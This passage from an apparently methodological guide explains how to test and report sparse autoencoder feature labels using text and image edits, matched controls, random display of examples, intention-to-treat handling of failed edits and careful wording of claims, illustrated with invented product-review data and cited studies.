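The study has no null edit and no deliberately irrelevant edit as a control. Its matched controls test something else, an added component that improves the choice between possible paths. The missing controls would have separated several explanations:

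- **Repainting a green light as green** would have shown how much of the change came from the image editor.
- **Turning a parked car red** would have shown whether the features respond to red objects in general.
- **Adding a pedestrian well away from the road** would have shown whether the features respond to any pedestrian or only to one in the car's way. The study treats such an edit as a failure, but it would make a good control.

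The researchers had a partial control in the 95 images in which a red light turned green. Suppose turning a light red adds $c$ to a feature, turning a light green subtracts $c$, and the editing process adds $e$ in both cases. The two edits then change the feature by $c + e$ and $-c + e$. Half the difference is the effect of the colour, and half the sum is the effect of editing. This assumes that the two groups of scenes are similar and that the feature can fall as easily as it can rise, which isn't true of an inactive feature. Repainting lights in the same scenes would therefore be a better control.

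### What examples are good for

Researchers who rely on examples can rightly reply that an average hides things a reader needs to see. A table of mean changes wouldn't have revealed that the image editor deleted parked cars. A reader who sees the hedged reviews can also judge whether they sound uncertain or just clumsy.

Striking examples are also a good source of hypotheses. If the five reviews with the largest rises all contain the phrase "not sure", the researcher knows which control to write next. Selecting examples for this purpose does no harm, because the researcher later tests the hypothesis on new reviews.

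A single example can also refute a claim, but only if the claim covers every case. One clear case of activity on text that isn't reasoning refutes the claim that a feature is active only on reasoning, so the counterexamples that Ma and colleagues found are valid evidence even though a language model searched for them. But a review in which the hedge lowers the feature doesn't refute the claim that hedges raise it on average.

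### Displaying examples fairly

A paper can show unselected examples alongside striking ones. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that edits photographs to change a classifier's decision. The same approach would work for edits meant to raise the activation of an SAE feature.

The researchers drew 16 of 200 photographs at random, using a fixed seed so the draw could be repeated. They printed two attempts by each of six methods on all 16, omitting none, and framed each image in green or red to show whether the decision changed. The main text shows four of the 16. In the caption, the researchers say they chose these four as successes and direct readers to the full set.

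The labels matter because the four successes aren't typical. The method succeeded on 58.9% of photographs by a stricter measure that also requires a second classifier to change its decision. At that rate, four randomly chosen photographs would all be successes only about 12% of the time.

Bender and colleagues count the random display as part of the evaluation and give it more weight than most of their numerical scores. Classifiers and similar networks compute those scores, so an edit can score well by fooling all of them without changing anything meaningful. A rival method, SCE, reached 96.5% on the stricter measure, but the random sample showed that it often added masks and textures to faces.

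A fixed seed lets others repeat a random draw of examples, but a researcher could still try several seeds and keep the one that gives the most flattering examples, so the researcher should record the seed before the test. Sixteen examples are also too few to estimate the failure rate. Even if all 16 look right, the true rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

The researcher could draw 16 of the product reviews at random and print the base, hedged and neutral versions of each. Beside them, the researcher could show the activations of the same chosen and comparison features for every review, rather than the five features that moved most in each one. A separate panel could then show striking cases, with captions such as "largest excess change among 500 reviews". That panel should also include the review with the largest fall, since it is just as extreme and may reveal a fault in the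 edit.

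## Reporting the aggregate result

Randomly drawn examples show readers what the edits look like, but the evidence for the claim comes from the averages over all reviews. To judge those averages, readers need to know how the researcher chose the features and edits, how many cases dropped out, and what happened to the features that didn't respond.

### What to include

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should contain. Many would suit an edit test with little change.

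| What to report | In the product reviews |
|---|---|
| The quantity estimated, and what it covers | Mean excess change, for English reviews of household goods and hedges written by one researcher |
| The rule that fixed the features | Every feature whose label mentions uncertainty or doubt, and 50 matched comparison features |
| The rule that fixed the edits and controls | Instructions, position, length limits and every control tried |
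| The measurement | Model, layer, SAE, mean or maximum over tokens, scale, excluded tokens |
| The number of cases | Reviews drawn, excluded (with reasons), edited and analysed, and the number of different hedges |
| The change under each edit | The hedge and every control, side by side |
| The excess change and feature contrast | Each with its 95% interval |
| The spread | Results for each review and each feature |
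| Every feature tested | Including those that fell or stayed at zero |
| Later decisions | Analyses and exclusions added after seeing results |

Researchers often leave out the first item. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, observes that experiments on the internals of networks usually end in a single number with no interval. He proposes defining that number as an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions. For the reviews, this definition makes it clear that an average over one researcher's hedges may not apply to anyone else's.

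In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, for example, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) list which analyses they planned and which they designed after seeing the aggregate results. They also report that one planned criterion failed because it held in only one of four models, when it had to hold in at least three.

If the researcher chose the features by ranking, the researcher should also report how stable the ranking is. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends reporting stability for circuits, which are groups of network components that researchers believe carry out a task. It measures stability with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. As a preliminary guideline, it suggests an average above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. That threshold would be strict for a short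 list of features, since two lists of five that differ in one feature have an index of 4/6, or about 0.67.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows why the table should include the separate results and the failures. In its subject-verb test on GPT-2, the success rate of about 9% is an average over three random seeds, which gave 3.3%, 6.3% and 17.6%. The paper also reports results for randomly chosen features, which had a success rate of zero. With these features, the control edit left the preferred verb unchanged in 100% of prompts. Without the success rate, that 100% would look like perfect specificity, but an edit that does nothing always passes the control.

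A reporting checklist probably helps. A review of 50 evaluations found that trials in journals endorsing CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items more completely than trials elsewhere, though Hopewell and colleagues say this can't prove that endorsement was the cause. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues want similar guidelines for interpretability research in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), including a rule to use random or full data and report negative cases. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and a researcher could indeed fill in every row of the table above despite having used a poor control.

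### Failed edits

Some edits don't come out as intended. A language model may write a hedge that doesn't read as doubt, or an image editor may put a stop sign in a tree. Dropping these cases seems reasonable if the researcher's definition of failure doesn't depend on the result. Otherwise, dropping them removes evidence against the claim.

In this invented case, the hedge and the neutral sentence raise the chosen features equally on average. The researcher counts a hedge as having "worked" if the features rose.

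| Review | Change under the hedge | Change under the neutral sentence | Excess change | Did the hedge "work"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| **Mean, all six** | **1** | **1** | **0** | |
| **Mean, "successful" three** | **2** | **1** | **1** | |

Dropping three reviews turns an excess of zero into an excess of 1. Pairing doesn't prevent this, because the rule keeps reviews where the hedge happened to do well. A less obvious rule, such as keeping only the hedges that changed the model's predicted star rating, can have the same effect if the rating tends to move with the chosen features. The "successful" edits in the self-driving study raised the same concern.

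Social scientists do this too. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped participants who failed a check given after the treatment, usually a question about the text they had just read. They repeated one of these experiments, on American support for a nuclear strike, with 2,733 participants and kept everyone. The main finding was stronger with everyone included than with those who failed the check excluded. Exclusion can therefore hide an effect as well as create one, and it is hard to predict which.

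Excluding failures can bias the comparison even when failure rates are equal, as Aronow and colleagues prove, because different kinds of people may fail under each treatment. For example, hedges might fail mostly in enthusiastic reviews and neutral sentences mostly in very short ones. The remaining hedged and neutral texts would then come from different kinds of reviews, even if 10% of each had failed.

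The analysis preferred in trial guidelines keeps all participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they followed the treatment. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls this an intention-to-treat analysis and warns that leaving out people who deviated can introduce bias. Here, the equivalent main result is the average over all attempted edits, including the clumsy ones.

The researcher can then report a second result for the successful edits alone. Every review receives both edits, so the researcher can keep only the reviews in which both passed. Most experiments on people don't allow this, because a survey participant usually reads only one version of a text and nobody knows whether they would have passed the check on the other. The second result applies only to these reviews, and it is fair only if the people judging the edits see the texts and not the activations.

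If the editing tool returns no text, there is nothing to encode, so the feature values are missing. The researcher should report how often this happened for each edit and check whether the conclusion still holds under a pessimistic guess about the missing values.

### What one average can hide

Very different results can have the same average excess of 0.3. Each row below shows an invented set of five chosen features, with their excess changes measured in held-out standard deviations.

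| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respond | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One feature carries the result | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Opposite changes partly cancel | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.3 |

The sentence "the uncertainty features rose" describes only the first row. In the second, one feature rose, and the test did not support the labels of the other four. A plot with one dot and interval per feature, sorted by size, shows this difference. So does the mean without the largest feature, which is 0.28 in the first row and zero in the second.

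Feature sharding could explain the result in the third row, which would otherwise be strange for five features with the same label. Zhang and Wang use the term for pairs of features that have similar decoder directions but are active in different contexts. In one such pair, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They were active on 316 and 57 tokens in the sample, and on the same token only 7 times. Replacing "the" with a possessive could lower the first feature and raise the second, and might barely change their average.

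To show whether increases and decreases cancelled out, the researcher can count the features that rose and fell, and report the mean absolute change next to the ordinary mean. Random variation makes the mean absolute change positive even when the edit has no effect, so it needs a baseline for comparison. Cao and colleagues checked whether features that had responded to removing the alpha band also varied with natural alpha power in unedited recordings. Some features rose with alpha power and others fell, so the average correlation was −0.07, which alone would have suggested almost no relationship. The absolute correlation was higher than for matched features in all 27 configurations, averaging 0.14 compared with 0.10.

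Frequently active features can also dominate an average of unscaled changes. Suppose four rarely active features each rise by 0.5 in raw activation and one frequently active feature rises by 8. The mean rise is 2, and the frequently active feature contributes 80% of it. Reporting both raw and scaled changes reveals the problem, as does splitting the features into quartiles by their usual share of total activation, as Zhang and Wang do, and reporting each quartile separately.

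Zhang and Wang give another reason for the split. They asked a language model to rank three texts by how strongly they activated a feature, given the feature's description. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quartile with the largest share and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The gap is small and wasn't clear in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, but it suggests that the features with the most influence on a raw average have slightly less reliable labels.

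The average over inputs needs the same care. After Cao and colleagues matched their two edits for distortion, the 27 ratios had a mean of 1.42 but a median of 1.24. Dividing the average response to alpha removal by the average response to the control gave 1.17. The mean also combined three models with averages of 1.81, 1.41 and 1.02, so the third showed almost no difference between the edits. For the reviews, plotting a line from each review's neutral version to its hedged version would show whether most lines rise or a few steep ones produce the average.

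### A model results paragraph

The eight reviews in the worked example are enough to show the form. The paragraph adds some invented details about how the researcher chose and checked the cases.

We drew ten reviews at random and excluded two before editing because they were not in English. We made two versions of each of the other eight, one with a hedge added and one with a neutral sentence of equal length, using different sentences for each review. We analysed all eight. Before encoding any edited review, we chose five features by their published labels and 50 comparison features matched on how often and how strongly they are active. The hedges raised the chosen features by 1.0 standard deviations and the neutral sentences raised them by 0.7, an excess of 0.30 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.57). Four of the five features had a positive excess, from 0.3 to 0.5, and the fifth had none. The comparison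 features had an excess of 0.25, so the feature contrast was 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.21). The chosen features rose more under the hedges than under the neutral sentences, but we cannot tell whether their excess was larger than that of other features. Three readers who saw only the texts agreed that the hedged version of review 4 did not sound uncertain. We kept review 4 in the main analysis and also give the means without it.

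| | Mean | 95% interval | Reviews above zero | Mean without review 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change under the hedge, chosen features | 1.00 | 0.63 to 1.37 | 8 of 8 | 1.10 |
| Change under the neutral sentence, chosen features | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 8 of 8 | 0.73 |
| Excess change, chosen features | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.57 | 7 of 8 | 0.37 |
| Excess change, comparison features | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 7 of 8 | 0.29 |
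| **Feature contrast** | **0.05** | **−0.11 to 0.21** | **4 of 8** | **0.09** |

Leaving out review 4 would have made the result look better. The interval for the excess would be above zero (0.12 to 0.62), but the interval for the contrast would still include zero (−0.08 to 0.25). Reporting both versions lets readers see that the conclusion about specificity doesn't depend on this review.

### Wording for each claim

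Cao and colleagues recommend stopping at the strongest interpretation that the evidence reaches, and they call their own result only "relative sensitivity". For the reviews, the wording could be:

| What the intervals support | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A positive activation change | "The chosen features rose when we added a hedge." |
| Also a positive excess over each control | "They rose more than when we added a neutral sentence or a confident one." |
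| Also a positive feature contrast | "The extra rise was larger than in matched comparison features." |
| A contrast that could be zero or large enough to matter | "We could not tell whether the extra rise was specific to these features." |

Naming the controls in the sentence is safer than writing "specifically", because readers can then work out which controls are missing. The wording in the last row also avoids the claim "The rise was not specific to the chosen features", because the eight reviews don't show that.

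None of these results supports "the features detect uncertainty", because even a clear feature-specific rise could come from the words "not sure".

### Whether the network uses the feature

A feature-specific rise also doesn't show that the feature affects the network's output. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, two values inside a network are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. Across ordinary inputs, either value predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first alone doesn't change the output. A hedge that raised both values would raise them equally, so an edit test couldn't show which one the network uses.

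Their study measures how often real features behave like this. It covers four models with one SAE each, and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure effects. For each feature they compared two numbers:

- The probe coefficient is the slope of a line fitted across prompts. It gives the difference in the log-probability of the correct answer that goes with a one-unit difference along the feature's decoder direction at the last token.
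- The attribution estimates what happens when someone changes the activity directly. It is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right],$$

where $H$ is the network's activity at the SAE's layer, $\Delta(H)$ is the change made to it, and $F$ is the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the answer is to each part of the activity.

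They then switched features off one at a time and checked which number had predicted the direction of the effect.

| Model | Median size of the attribution, as a share of the probe coefficient | Direction correct, from gradients | Direction correct, from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

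For the typical feature, the association across prompts was more than 20 times as large as the attribution estimate of the effect of changing the feature. The attribution estimate seems to be the accurate one, because it almost exactly matched the measured effect of small steering steps.

The probe's poor record on direction is partly due to its reading only the last token. It predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong answer. When they averaged over tokens instead, this problem nearly disappeared, but the probe and the attribution still had opposite signs in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

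In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that ranked first for the task hardly changed this probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues say they picked this example after the main analysis, as an illustration.

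The study contains no input edits, and it measures only short answers, at one layer of each model. Its scores come from comparing ordinary prompts, which is weaker evidence about what raises a feature than a controlled edit. But a controlled edit doesn't show which feature changed the output either. Adding a hedge changes many features at once, and if the model then predicts a lower star rating, any of them could be responsible.

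To find out whether the "uncertainty" features affect the predicted rating, the researcher could leave the hedge in the review, reset those features to their values in the neutral version, and see whether the rating recovers. The hedge and the neutral sentence have the same number of tokens, so the researcher can match the values position by position. Resetting the comparison features in the same way would show whether any similar set of features has as large an effect.
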